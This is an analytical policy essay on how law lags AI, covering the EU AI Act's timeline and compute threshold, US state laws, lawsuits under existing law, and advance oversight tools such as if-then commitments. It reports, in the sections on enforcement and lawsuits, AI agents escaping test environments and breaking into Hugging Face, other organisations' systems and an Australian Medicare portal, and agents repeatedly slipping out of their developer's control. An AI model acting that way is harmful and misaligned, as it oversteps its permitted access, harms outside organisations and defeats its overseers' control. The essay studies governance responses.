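The EU's AI Act is a good test of premise 3, that more change now happens before a rule takes effect. The European Commission proposed the Act on 21 April 2021 and gained the power to enforce its rules on the most capable models on 2 August 2026, a little over 63 months later.

| Date | The AI Act | The technology |
| --- | --- | --- |
| April 2021 | The Commission proposes the Act | OpenAI offers GPT-3, which continues a piece of text, to approved customers |
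| Late 2022 | EU governments agree on their position on 6 December | OpenAI releases ChatGPT on 30 November |
| June 2023 | The European Parliament adopts its position | GPT-4 has been on sale since March |
| December 2023 | Parliament and the governments agree on a text | Google announces its first Gemini models |
| August 2024 | The Act enters into force | A month later, OpenAI releases o1, which reasons at length before it answers |
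| August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose AI models begin | OpenAI releases GPT-5 |
| August 2026 | The Commission can enforce those duties | OpenAI and Anthropic have just disclosed that their models broke into other organisations' systems |

### The chapter missing from the first draft

The 2021 proposal sorted AI by what people use it for. It banned a few uses, such as scoring citizens on their behaviour, and set strict requirements for "high-risk" ones, such as screening job applicants or deciding who gets a loan. A general-purpose AI model can screen applicants, write malware and draft a speech, so it did not clearly fit any one category.

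Governments noticed the problem before ChatGPT existed. In November 2021 Slovenia, which was chairing the Council, added an article on general-purpose systems to the draft. A year later, six days after ChatGPT's release, governments adopted a position that extended some of the high-risk rules to these systems but left the details to a later act. Parliament then proposed separate duties for the developers of large models. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy objected and asked for self-regulation through codes of conduct. Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany were young companies that hoped to compete with the American developers. The negotiators settled the matter that December in three days of talks, though they spent much of that time on a separate dispute over police use of facial recognition.

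The result was a new chapter in the law, which requires every developer of a general-purpose model to document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm, including cyberattacks and loss of control, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). One member of the expert panel in *Governing rapid technological change* thought that the original approach couldn't handle general-purpose models well, but that treating them separately gave the law a chance of lasting.

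Negotiators also had to replace the definition of AI, which had depended on a list of programming techniques. Much of the rest of the proposal changed little. It already required companies to tell people when they are dealing with a machine and to label deepfakes, 19 months before most people had used a chatbot. Those duties started to apply in August 2026 in much the same form. The ban on systems that manipulate people in harmful ways also remained. These rules concern what a system does to a person, so better models didn't make them obsolete.

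### Why the law counts computations

The duties for the most advanced models need a test for which models are advanced. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, a model presumably belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. One such operation is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. For the usual kind of language model, a good estimate of the total is

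training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

where the parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model and the tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. A model with 100 billion parameters that trains on 15 trillion tokens needs about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just below the threshold.

Lawmakers chose this number because a developer can calculate it before training starts, while a model's abilities can be tested only once the model exists. The number is not considered a measure of danger, but it is hard to argue about, it roughly tracked ability at the time, and it spared small companies. Outside estimates put GPT-4 at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, and very few other models came close when the negotiators agreed on the figure.

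The count covers everything a developer does to improve a model before release, including later rounds of training, but not the computing the model does when someone uses it. That omission mattered little in 2023, when a chatbot began its answer almost at once. Models like o1 get better answers by first writing out a long chain of reasoning. A model does about two operations per parameter for each token it writes, so our model with 100 billion parameters needs about 10¹⁴ operations for a 500-token answer, and 10¹⁶ if it reasons for 50,000 tokens. This hundredfold increase in computing may let the model solve problems it used to fail, without changing its legal status.

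The first clear case was R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, 13 months after the agreement. It roughly matched o1 on mathematics and programming tests. Its underlying model used 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the threshold. The threshold has also become less selective. By June 2025 Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above it, most of them no longer among the best.

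The Act has ways to correct for this. The Commission can add a model below the threshold to the group, a developer above it can argue that its model doesn't belong there, and the Commission can change the threshold without the full legislative procedure. In the panel, 78% rated such updates as important for keeping the law current, though the expert who was hopeful about the new chapter warned that they had been slow. The threshold is therefore a tolerable first filter but a poor definition. Nothing suggests that it caused the EU's difficulties in 2026, since the developers involved were two of the largest in the world and their best models are almost certainly far above it.

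### Why the oldest rules will arrive last

The rules on high-risk uses were in the 2021 draft, and most of them were due to apply on 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission, the EU postponed them in July 2026 to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The rules on general-purpose models, which were not in the draft, had already applied for a year.

The speed of the technology does not seem to be the main cause of late rules, because one would then expect rules for older problems to apply first. Software that screens job applicants is an old problem by AI standards. Reuters reported in 2018 that Amazon had abandoned a recruiting tool because it marked down women's CVs. The EU's requirements for such tools will not apply until nine years after that report.

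The official explanation, in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), is that the technical standards were late and so were the national bodies meant to supervise companies. The Commission had asked for the standards in May 2023, before the law was final, and wanted them by April 2025. This timetable was optimistic, because standards usually take about three years. The rules for general-purpose AI depended less on standards and national bodies. Outside experts, consulting the companies and others, wrote a code of practice for these rules in about ten months, and the Commission's AI Office alone supervises the few dozen companies concerned.

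Companies also wanted the delay. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European firms, including Airbus and Mistral, publicly asked for a two-year pause. The Commission refused, then proposed a postponement that November. The postponement was part of a general campaign to reduce the burden on business. By mid-2026 the Commission had proposed ten packages to simplify EU law on subjects from farming to chemicals, according to the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Late standards were a real obstacle, but a government that cared more about the rules than about the burden could have issued temporary guidance. The original proposal left room for that by letting the Commission start the high-risk rules early if standards or official guidance were ready, according to CADE's *EU’s Digital Omnibus proposes major delay to AI Act high-risk rules*. The final law set fixed dates instead.

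The postponement itself became law quickly. The Commission proposed it on 19 November 2025, and it entered into force eight months later, on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline. EU laws agreed at first reading usually take about twice as long. Everyone involved knew that the original rules would apply if they missed the deadline. Deadlines of this kind also sped up OSHA's standards.

The same law contains a new ban on something the 2021 draft did not cover. Around the start of 2026, people used Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, to make sexualised images of real women and children. In May, Parliament and the governments agreed to ban AI systems that generate such material without the person's consent. Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* links the ban directly to the Grok scandal. The ban covers systems built for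 the purpose and systems that foreseeably produce such images because they lack reasonable safeguards. It applies from 2 December 2026, about 11 months after the scandal.

That figure depends heavily on the starting date. An app called DeepNude, which turned photographs of clothed women into fake nudes, caused an outcry in June 2019. Counted from then, the response took more than seven years. Legislators knew about the harm while negotiating the original Act but did not cover it.

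### From break-in to investigation

The rules for general-purpose AI faced their first serious challenge within days of becoming enforceable. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations, also during tests.

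Officials told Reuters on 31 July that both companies had briefed the Commission before going public (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). From 2 August the Commission could demand information, require access to a model, impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover and order a model off the market. Its AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). These went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, 2026).

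Regulators took longer to ask about the break-ins themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, which became public in mid-October (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). By 6 December the Commission was still assessing the replies, and formal investigations could open that month or slip to January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Regulators were talking to the companies within days, but they took about three months to ask binding questions about the incidents and, on that timetable, would take five or six months to open an investigation.

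Response time doesn't fit this case well because the rule already existed. Since August 2025, the Act had required developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce serious risks. This is the best evidence in the Act's favour. Without the chapter that imposed this duty, the Commission would have spent the autumn of 2026 considering whether to propose a law.

The Act may still have a gap, because it exempts research and testing that a company does before it puts a model on the market, and both break-ins happened during tests. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, but some lawyers doubt that the law reaches that far. The exemption made sense in product safety law, since a toaster being tested in a laboratory can't hurt a customer at home. Here the technology did outpace the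 law, because an AI agent with an internet connection can do damage outside the laboratory before anyone has bought it.

The year's wait before enforcement also left the Commission without the power to insist on access to AI models. The EU asked for access to Anthropic's Mythos model for months before the company agreed in June 2026, The Next Web reported. The legislature had chosen the delay to let companies get used to the rules, and nothing about the technology required it.

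In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, but the government learned of it only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". No legislature could have responded during those three months, and measuring response time from the first public evidence leaves them out. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents without undue delay, which may be one reason why EU officials learned of their cases before newspapers reported them.

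### American states, Congress and Britain

California wrote its rules for advanced models faster than the EU did, though its first attempt failed. The legislature passed a safety bill, SB 1047, in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. He objected that it singled out models by their size and cost when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. Exactly a year after the veto, he signed a milder law, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents to the state, normally within 15 days.

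After ChatGPT's release, California took 37 months to put binding duties on the developers of such models, and the EU took 32. The EU looks slow mainly because it started in 2021 with a much broader law.

SB 53 uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European figure, and requires a state agency to recommend every year whether to update its definitions. Under the law's provision on losing control of a model, an event counts as a critical incident only if somebody dies or is injured, so a break-in that physically harms nobody may not have to be reported. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, about four months after it happened. New York's RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, but Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 with a start date of January 2027.

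Much of the argument in Congress has been about whether states should be allowed to regulate AI. In mid-2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a plan that would have stopped states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. President Trump then ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws in court. Federal policy had already reversed once. President Biden's order of October 2023 required developers to tell the government about models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It took effect much faster than a statute could have, but Trump cancelled it 15 months later, on his first day back in office. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* notes that federal and state legislators have introduced hundreds of AI bills, so Congress isn't held back by a shortage of drafts.

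Congress can act when its members agree. The Take It Down Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. Senators introduced it in June 2024, the House passed it by 409 votes to 2, and it became law in May 2025, before the Grok scandal. Deepfake software was improving as quickly as the rest of AI during those 11 months, but Congress could agree on this law because almost none of its members wanted to defend the people using the software.

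Britain has so far chosen not to legislate for advanced AI. In March 2023 the government asked existing regulators to apply a set of principles, without a new law. That November it hosted a summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries and the EU signed a declaration on AI risks. A new government said in July 2024 that it would seek to regulate the most powerful models, but more than two years later it still had no bill. A parliamentary committee called for one in September 2026. Prime Minister Andy Burnham indicated that international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). He wants to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to agree on a "Manchester Compact", which would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks.

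There is a decent argument for this order. The leading developers are mostly American and Chinese, so a British law could govern what they sell in Britain but not much of what they do at home. The G20 includes both countries, but it also includes many others that would have to agree, and its declarations aren't binding. In the 2024 panel, 86% of the experts wanted strong global instruments by the end of the decade, but only 28% thought them likely. The EU made its own law while taking part in the same summits, so Parliament could also pass a bill while the talks go on. The absence of a British law in 2026 is therefore the result of a decision, which faster procedures would not have changed.

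### How much of the delay came from speed

At least four developments in AI between 2021 and 2026 were relevant to the text of the AI Act. General-purpose chatbots required a new chapter, and easy tools for making fake nudes required a new ban. Models that compute more at the time of use weakened a threshold, and agents that can break out of a test may have exposed an exemption that needs rewriting. By contrast, the EU's privacy law kept the same eleven chapters throughout, even though it took 76 months from proposal to application, longer than the AI Act. This difference matches the prediction of premise 3, though two laws are a tiny sample.

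That the technology moved fast doesn't mean its speed made the law late. The 63 months divide roughly like this:

| Period | Length | What filled it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Proposal to ChatGPT | 19 months | Ordinary negotiation within Parliament and among governments |
| ChatGPT to political agreement | 12 months | New rules for general-purpose models, along with older disputes |
| Agreement to entry into force | 8 months | Final drafting, translation and formal votes |
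| Entry into force to first duties | 12 months | Time for companies to prepare |
| First duties to enforcement | 12 months | A further period without penalties |

Changes in AI can have lengthened only the second period, and during it the negotiators were also arguing about facial recognition and about French and German industry. The last two periods total 24 months, a length the legislature chose. Companies need time to comply with a new law, but developers had known the substance of these duties since December 2023. If the legislature had allowed one year instead of two, the Commission would have had its powers in August 2025, almost a year before the break-ins.

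The drafters seem to have chosen roughly the delay that EU laws normally allow. But models' time horizons were doubling every few months, so the models that the Commission could inspect in August 2026 were very different from the ones legislators had in mind when they set the date.

In mid-2024, *Governing rapid technological change* asked the panel whether AI would develop too fast for governments over the next ten years, and 81% thought it likely or very likely. The expert who denied that regulation always lags cited the privacy law and the AI Act as technology-neutral, and argued that regulation sets out values to which new technologies must conform. On this view, it is a mistake to ask whether the law has kept up with technology.

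The duty to tell people when they are talking to a machine supports that expert's view, but the general-purpose chapter doesn't, since it exists because the neutral scheme had no place for the most important products of the decade. The privacy law shows a different weakness, which is that a law can apply to a new technology and still make little difference if nobody enforces it. The study suggests that models like ChatGPT are hardly compatible with the privacy law, yet they came into wide use across Europe.

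The 29 panellists were those who answered out of 203 invited, and only three of the 41 responses over two rounds came from industry, so the group was not representative. They agreed most strongly on the need for resources. 84% rated sufficient resources for the AI Office and national authorities as important for keeping the AI Act effective as technology changes, a higher share than for a neutral definition of AI or the risk-based approach. In 2026, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety (Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). A report by the think tank Pour Demain, cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, recommended at least 160 people by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone. The EU could hire them without amending the Act, though it would need money and a few rounds of recruitment.

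## What existing law does before new rules arrive

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, while the European Commission was still deciding whether to open a formal investigation under the AI Act. The state sued under a 1930s ban on unfair business practices and an 1872 public nuisance statute, neither of which mentions AI.

Governance lag counts only rules made for a technology, so it leaves out older laws like these. American cars went 70 years without federal design standards, but a court held a manufacturer responsible for a defective wheel after only 20 years. If existing law already deals with most harms, premise 4 is much weaker, because governments have less to prepare.

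### How courts and agencies stretch old rules

In 1910 Donald MacPherson's Buick collapsed when the wooden spokes of one wheel broke. Under the usual rule, a manufacturer owed a duty of care only to whoever had bought the product from it, which here meant a car dealer. Courts had made an exception for a mislabelled poison, and New York's judges had extended it to a badly built scaffold and an exploding coffee urn. In 1916 Judge Benjamin Cardozo looked for the reason behind these decisions. In each case, a careless maker had put people in danger and could have foreseen that someone other than the buyer would use the product. The same was true of a car, so Buick had to pay. Other states gradually adopted the same rule without needing new legislation.

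The analogy had limits. Negligence law covered wheels that broke, but for a long time it did not cover dashboards that injured people in a crash. In 1966 a federal appeals court held that General Motors had no duty to make its cars safe in collisions, because collisions were not part of their intended use. Another court disagreed in 1968, the year the federal design standards took effect. Judges can also choose a bad analogy and keep it for decades. In 1928 the US Supreme Court decided that tapping a telephone line was not a search, since the police had not entered the house, and it did not abandon that reasoning until 1967.

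Courts now apply old rules to AI in the same way. In November 2022, Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this in February 2024 and awarded the customer about C$800 for negligent misrepresentation, the same claim he could have brought if an employee had misinformed him.

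Agencies can also use broad powers they already have. Since 1938 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has been able to act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices. On 14 October 2026 it sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal demands for documents about safety incidents, according to an Axios report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). The EU's formal requests about the break-ins became public at about the same time, so the EU's AI law gave the Commission no clear lead over the FTC at this stage.

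The FTC isn't always so quick. The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used facial recognition from 2012 to 2020 and wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. The FTC did not act until December 2023, when it banned the chain from using the technology for five years.

### California's suit over the break-in

OpenAI disclosed the break-in on 21 July. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on 29 September (*Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). The lawsuit came 118 days after the disclosure.

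Unfair competition law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI promised secure, monitored testing while ignoring or missing signs that its agents had already escaped. The claim is much like one against a food company that lied about its hygiene. A public nuisance endangers or obstructs a whole community, as a polluted river does. The state argues that unsafe AI testing is a nuisance because it threatens anyone with a computer connected to the internet.

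Neither law distinguishes between a test and a product on sale, so these two claims have no equivalent of the AI Act's research exemption, which may protect OpenAI in Europe. The main advantage of technology-neutral law is that it relies on fewer assumptions about how a technology will cause harm, so fewer can become outdated.

California wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the conduct. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) includes a response from OpenAI's spokesperson, who said the suit singles out one company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He also pointed to the reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened since July.

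Filing within four months is fast, but a lawsuit doesn't bind the defendant until a judge issues an order or the parties settle, which can take many years. Santa Clara County sued the makers of lead paint in 2000, and its public nuisance claim ended in a $305 million settlement in 2019. A judge can issue a temporary order much sooner if the state proves an urgent need.

### Asking a judge to halt frontier AI

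Four days before California sued, four nonprofits filed a much more ambitious case in the same San Francisco court against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026) describes the two orders they want. One would bar the companies from developing or deploying any system more capable than their best one on the day of the complaint. The other would bar them from letting AI autonomously conduct or direct research into more capable systems.

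The first order would be hard to apply because benchmarks can rank models but, as Lewis argued, don't provide one agreed scale of ability. A new model might be better at designing proteins and slightly worse at law, and a judge would have to decide whether it was "more capable" overall. The second order avoids this problem because it concerns how a company does its research, though a judge would still have to decide how much human direction is enough.

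Florida has asked for something similar. It sued OpenAI in June over the safety of ChatGPT, and on 28 September it sought a temporary order to stop the company from building new models without independent guardrails (Stan, *Stop calling it safe*, 2026). The judge had not ruled by mid-November, but an OpenAI spokesperson said the company had paused training its most capable models after Florida's filing and would not resume until it had added safeguards. The lawsuit may not have caused the pause, since several other governments were investigating OpenAI by then. If it did contribute, a lawsuit under existing law influenced frontier AI development within weeks, before any ruling.

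Existing law can also discourage companies from slowing down. Another suit accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business of illegally agreeing to slow AI development. A company could therefore be sued both for developing AI too fast and for agreeing with competitors to slow down.

### Six years to decide an ordinary copyright case

Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal database whose editors write "headnotes", short summaries of the points of law in each court decision. ROSS Intelligence, a small company, wanted to build a search tool that answered legal questions. It hired a contractor to write thousands of questions and answers, many based on Westlaw headnotes, and trained its software on this material.

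American copyright law permits some copying without permission as "fair use". Judges consider the purpose of the copying, the kind of work, how much the defendant copied, and the effect on the market for the original. At the appeal hearing in Thomson Reuters's case against ROSS, the judges asked what ROSS had copied, why, and whether its product competed with the original, according to Law360's *4 Key Takeaways From 3rd Circ. Arguments Over AI Training*. Lawyers had asked the same questions about photocopiers and video recorders. On 29 September 2026 the US Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit ruled for Thomson Reuters and called the dispute an "ordinary copyright case" (Law360, *3rd Circ. Calls Westlaw AI Fight 'Ordinary Copyright Case'*).

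Thomson Reuters sued ROSS on 6 May 2020, about three weeks before OpenAI published its paper on GPT-3. The appeal ruling came almost six years and five months after the lawsuit began. That was 13 months longer than the AI Act took to get from proposal to enforcement of its rules on general-purpose models, even though the court already had a rule to apply. ROSS had shut down in January 2021, blaming the cost of the lawsuit.

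The ruling settled little. According to The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026), the Third Circuit distinguished ROSS's search tool from generative AI, so the larger dispute about chatbots remains open. The trial judge had first left most of the case to a jury, but changed his mind in February 2025. Some copyright specialists think both courts were wrong. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticises how they applied the doctrine of merger, under which nobody can own the wording of an idea if it can be expressed in only a few ways. That objection matters for headnotes because an editor summarising a legal rule often has little choice of words.

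### Critics who reject the idea of lag

The Australian law professor Lyria Bennett Moses thinks the complaint that law lags behind technology is too vague to be useful. In *Recurring Dilemmas* (2007), she identifies more specific problems. Lawmakers may need a special rule for a new technology, people may not know how an existing rule applies, a rule may cover too much or too little, or it may rest on facts that are no longer true. ROSS's case was about uncertainty over how an existing rule applied, which a court can resolve. The AI Act's exemption for testing may cover too much, and fixing that may need an amendment.

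Her argument exposes a weakness in r × L, which counts every change in a technology as work for lawmakers, even though most changes, such as a faster chip, cause none of these problems. The best reply is to count only the changes that do cause one. At least four developments between 2021 and 2026 affected the text of the AI Act, which is far fewer than the number of new models but still enough to make a law out of date before it is fully in force.

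Sheila Jasanoff, who studies science and society at Harvard, has a different objection. In *Science at the Bar* (1995) and *The Ethics of Invention* (2016), she argues that law helps create technologies as well as reacting to them. In June 1980, for example, the US Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that a company could patent a genetically modified bacterium. When Genentech sold shares to the public four months later, investors had good reason to believe that biotechnology firms could patent their inventions. In Jasanoff's view, describing law as lagging behind technology hides legal choices like this one and can persuade the public to leave early decisions to experts, as at Asilomar.

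She is right that technology doesn't develop first and come under the law afterwards. But the patent case also supports the other side, because it shows that law can shape a technology from the start and still be late in dealing with its harms. Opponents warned the Supreme Court about the dangers of genetic engineering, and the majority answered that those concerns were for Congress. The law gave companies property rights before it gave the public binding protection.

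In *Structuring Techlaw* (2021), Crootof and Ard argue that lawyers waste effort asking whether each new technology is exceptional. They find that new technologies always raise the same three kinds of uncertainty: whether and how existing law applies, whether it still achieves its aims, and which institution should decide. ROSS's case mainly involves the first. The nonprofits' case sharply raises the third, because one state judge would decide whether five of the world's largest AI developers may build better models.

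This approach should help lawyers learn from earlier cases, but recognising a familiar question doesn't help courts answer it sooner. The judges in ROSS's case knew which questions to ask, and the answer still took more than six years. Courts will also have more questions to answer if technology raises familiar ones more often.

### Critics who accept the lag and welcome it

Adam Thierer, a free-market policy analyst, accepts that law changes more slowly than technology, but doesn't think lawmakers should try to catch up. In *Permissionless Innovation* (2014), he argues that people should be free to experiment by default, and that governments should restrict a technology only when there is good evidence of serious harm. He thinks that restrictions based on fear of the worst case prevent people from discovering a technology's greatest benefits, and that existing fraud, contract and injury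 law can deal with many problems after they appear.

His favourite example is the American internet of the 1990s, which grew with few rules of its own. In 1995 a New York court applied ordinary defamation law and held that the online service Prodigy could be liable for what its users posted. Congress overrode that approach within a year by passing one of those few rules, Section 230, which protects websites from most such claims. The best example of waiting to regulate therefore depended on an early law written for the technology, although that law favoured the companies.

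In *Law Proofing the Future*, the law professor Gregory Dickinson describes a cycle in which people admire a new technology, then fear it, then demand a law. He argues that the law tends to be bad because legislators can't know how the technology will develop and large companies have the most influence over its text. Once passed, the law is hard to correct. Dickinson would rather let judges adapt general principles case by case, and thinks new laws should be "rare, modest, and general".

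Some early rules did age as badly as he expects. In 1865 the British Parliament, with heavy steam engines in mind, required someone to walk ahead of every road locomotive with a red flag and limited locomotives to four miles an hour in the country and two in towns. Parliament dropped the flag in 1878, but the speed limits and the requirement that someone walk ahead remained until 1896, after the first cars had reached Britain.

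There is also decent evidence that rules can hurt small companies. Dickinson notes that the social network Bluesky withdrew from Mississippi because of a law requiring websites to check users' ages. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) studied 4.1 million apps in Google's store and estimated that the EU's privacy law caused about a third of them to leave and that the number of new apps fell by half.

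The privacy law is weak evidence against acting early, though. It replaced a 1995 directive and took effect decades after companies began processing personal data by computer, so it shows the burden a demanding rule can impose at any time. Lawmakers can also exempt small companies. California's SB 53 puts its main duties on the largest developers, so it is less likely to protect them from smaller rivals.

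The history of factories and steamboats is a stronger objection to Dickinson's view. Judges adapted negligence law to factory accidents case by case, but in employers' favour, and most workers waited about seventy years for compensation statutes. Steamboat passengers could also sue, and the 1838 Act made their cases easier, but Langlois and colleagues found a measurable effect only from the inspections of 1852. These two cases show that general law can fail for decades while a better rule is available, though they don't show that inspection always works better than lawsuits.

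Waiting also determines who has to campaign for a change. Crootof and Ard point out that a permissive approach puts this burden on the people a technology harms, while a precautionary one puts it on those who profit from it. Those who profit are usually fewer, richer and better organised, so they have a better chance of getting a bad rule corrected. The companies that asked for a delay to the AI Act's high-risk rules eventually got one. People injured by an unregulated product may not know that others have the same problem.

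### Where general law runs out

Courts can forbid conduct before it causes harm, but they generally want proof that the harm is likely and imminent. The nonprofits cite a statement by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI's future has about a 25% chance of going "really, really badly". That number is alarming for a policymaker, but a judge can't use it to determine which model will cause what harm, or when. Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* reports that lawyers doubt anyone can sue to prevent such a disaster.

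The prospect of a lawsuit can still make a company careful. The economist Steven Shavell explained in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) that this works poorly when the company couldn't pay for the harm or would probably avoid being sued. Suppose a company is worth $10 billion and its product has a 1% chance of causing $100 billion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, but the company can lose only what it has, so its expected loss is $100 million. If it cares only about money, it won't spend $200 million on a safeguard that removes the risk, even though that is only a fifth of the expected damage.

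Insurance would normally help, because an insurer that has to pay for accidents will ask for precautions. But Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites Anthropic's warning to investors that the entire insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Part of Shavell's argument, however, supports Dickinson. Liability lets companies choose the precautions, which is an advantage when they understand a risk much better than regulators do.

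General law is also a poor way to get information. A prosecutor can demand documents, but usually needs to know first that something has happened. California learned of the break-in from OpenAI's announcement, and OpenAI learned of it only when Hugging Face complained. According to Bonta's complaint, OpenAI has since admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but answered the state's subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages. These are allegations, but the Commission also complained that the documents it first received were insufficient. A law made for AI can require reports from every developer before anyone suspects a problem, while a subpoena reaches only the companies under investigation.

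Finally, a plaintiff must have standing, the right to sue. Since 2004, private plaintiffs under California's unfair competition law have needed to show that they lost money or property. The nonprofits argue that they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the dangers of AI (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). In 2023 the California Supreme Court let a doctors' association sue the insurer Aetna on similar grounds, because its staff had spent time responding to the insurer's policy. Federal courts are stricter, and in 2024 the US Supreme Court refused to let an organisation create standing by spending money to oppose a defendant.

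The attorney general doesn't need to show a loss of this kind, so California can bring cases that private groups can't. But enforcement then depends on whether one elected official has the staff and the will to sue. A company that trains a dangerous model and keeps it on its own servers may not have harmed anyone yet, and if the company has no duty to report the model, the attorney general may not know it exists.

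## Ways to prepare oversight in advance

A government that wants to learn about such a model before it does harm has to arrange that in advance. Premise 4 is a recommendation to prepare, but it doesn't specify what to prepare. So one government might write a complete rule and wait for a signal to apply it, while another might only hire some engineers.

| Method | What people settle beforehand | What sets it off | Who acts |
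| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trigger | An event and its consequence | A measurement | A regulator, or the company that made the promise |
| Delegated power | The purpose and limits of a power | An agency's judgment | The agency |
| Review or expiry date | A date | The calendar | Usually the legislature |
| Standing staff | People, money and access | Nothing, because they work all the time | Inspectors or outside evaluators |
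| AI tools for regulators | Software, data and permission to use both | Incoming data | Officials who check the results |
| Slowing development | A limit on what developers may do | An agreement, an order or a company's own decision | The developers |

### Triggers and if-then commitments

A trigger is a measurable event, chosen in advance, that brings a prepared rule or safeguard into force. For example, after the crash of October 1987, the New York Stock Exchange agreed to halt trading for an hour if the Dow Jones share index fell by 250 points in a day, which was then about 12%. The index more than tripled over the next nine years, so a fall of 250 points became much less serious. In October 1997, even after the exchange had raised its thresholds, a drop of about 7% was enough to end trading for the day. The exchange switched to percentage thresholds in 1998. In March 2020, a later version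 of the rule automatically stopped trading four times in ten days.

Automatic trading halts work because everyone can see the stock index at every moment, and an unnecessary halt does little harm. AI developers, however, can only estimate what their models can do, and they could lose their lead if they halt.

AI companies use triggers in what they call if-then commitments, in which a company promises to take a certain precaution if a model can do a certain dangerous thing. The best-known one is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023. It listed abilities that would require stronger safeguards, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and Anthropic promised to pause if the safeguards weren't ready. The policy clearly worked at least once, in May 2025, when Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached the threshold for such weapons and so released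 the model under the stricter safeguards.

In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew its unilateral pause commitments, arguing that stopping alone would leave development to less careful competitors. Critics cited the withdrawal that November, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). Anthropic may be right about its competitors, but it also had competitors in 2023, when it made the commitments. A company can easily promise to pause while the dangerous ability seems years away, then cancel the promise when the ability gets close.

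Law can only partly fix this. California can fine a large developer that breaks its own published safety plan, but the developer is allowed to change the plan if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

People may also disagree about whether the event has happened. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, which METR read, Anthropic put its best estimate just below two and said the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated from the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration is a doubling of progress, so a difference far smaller than the measurement error could determine whether the company has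 reached it.

Outside review helps somewhat. In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was low. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public text.

### Where to set a trigger for a 160-hour model

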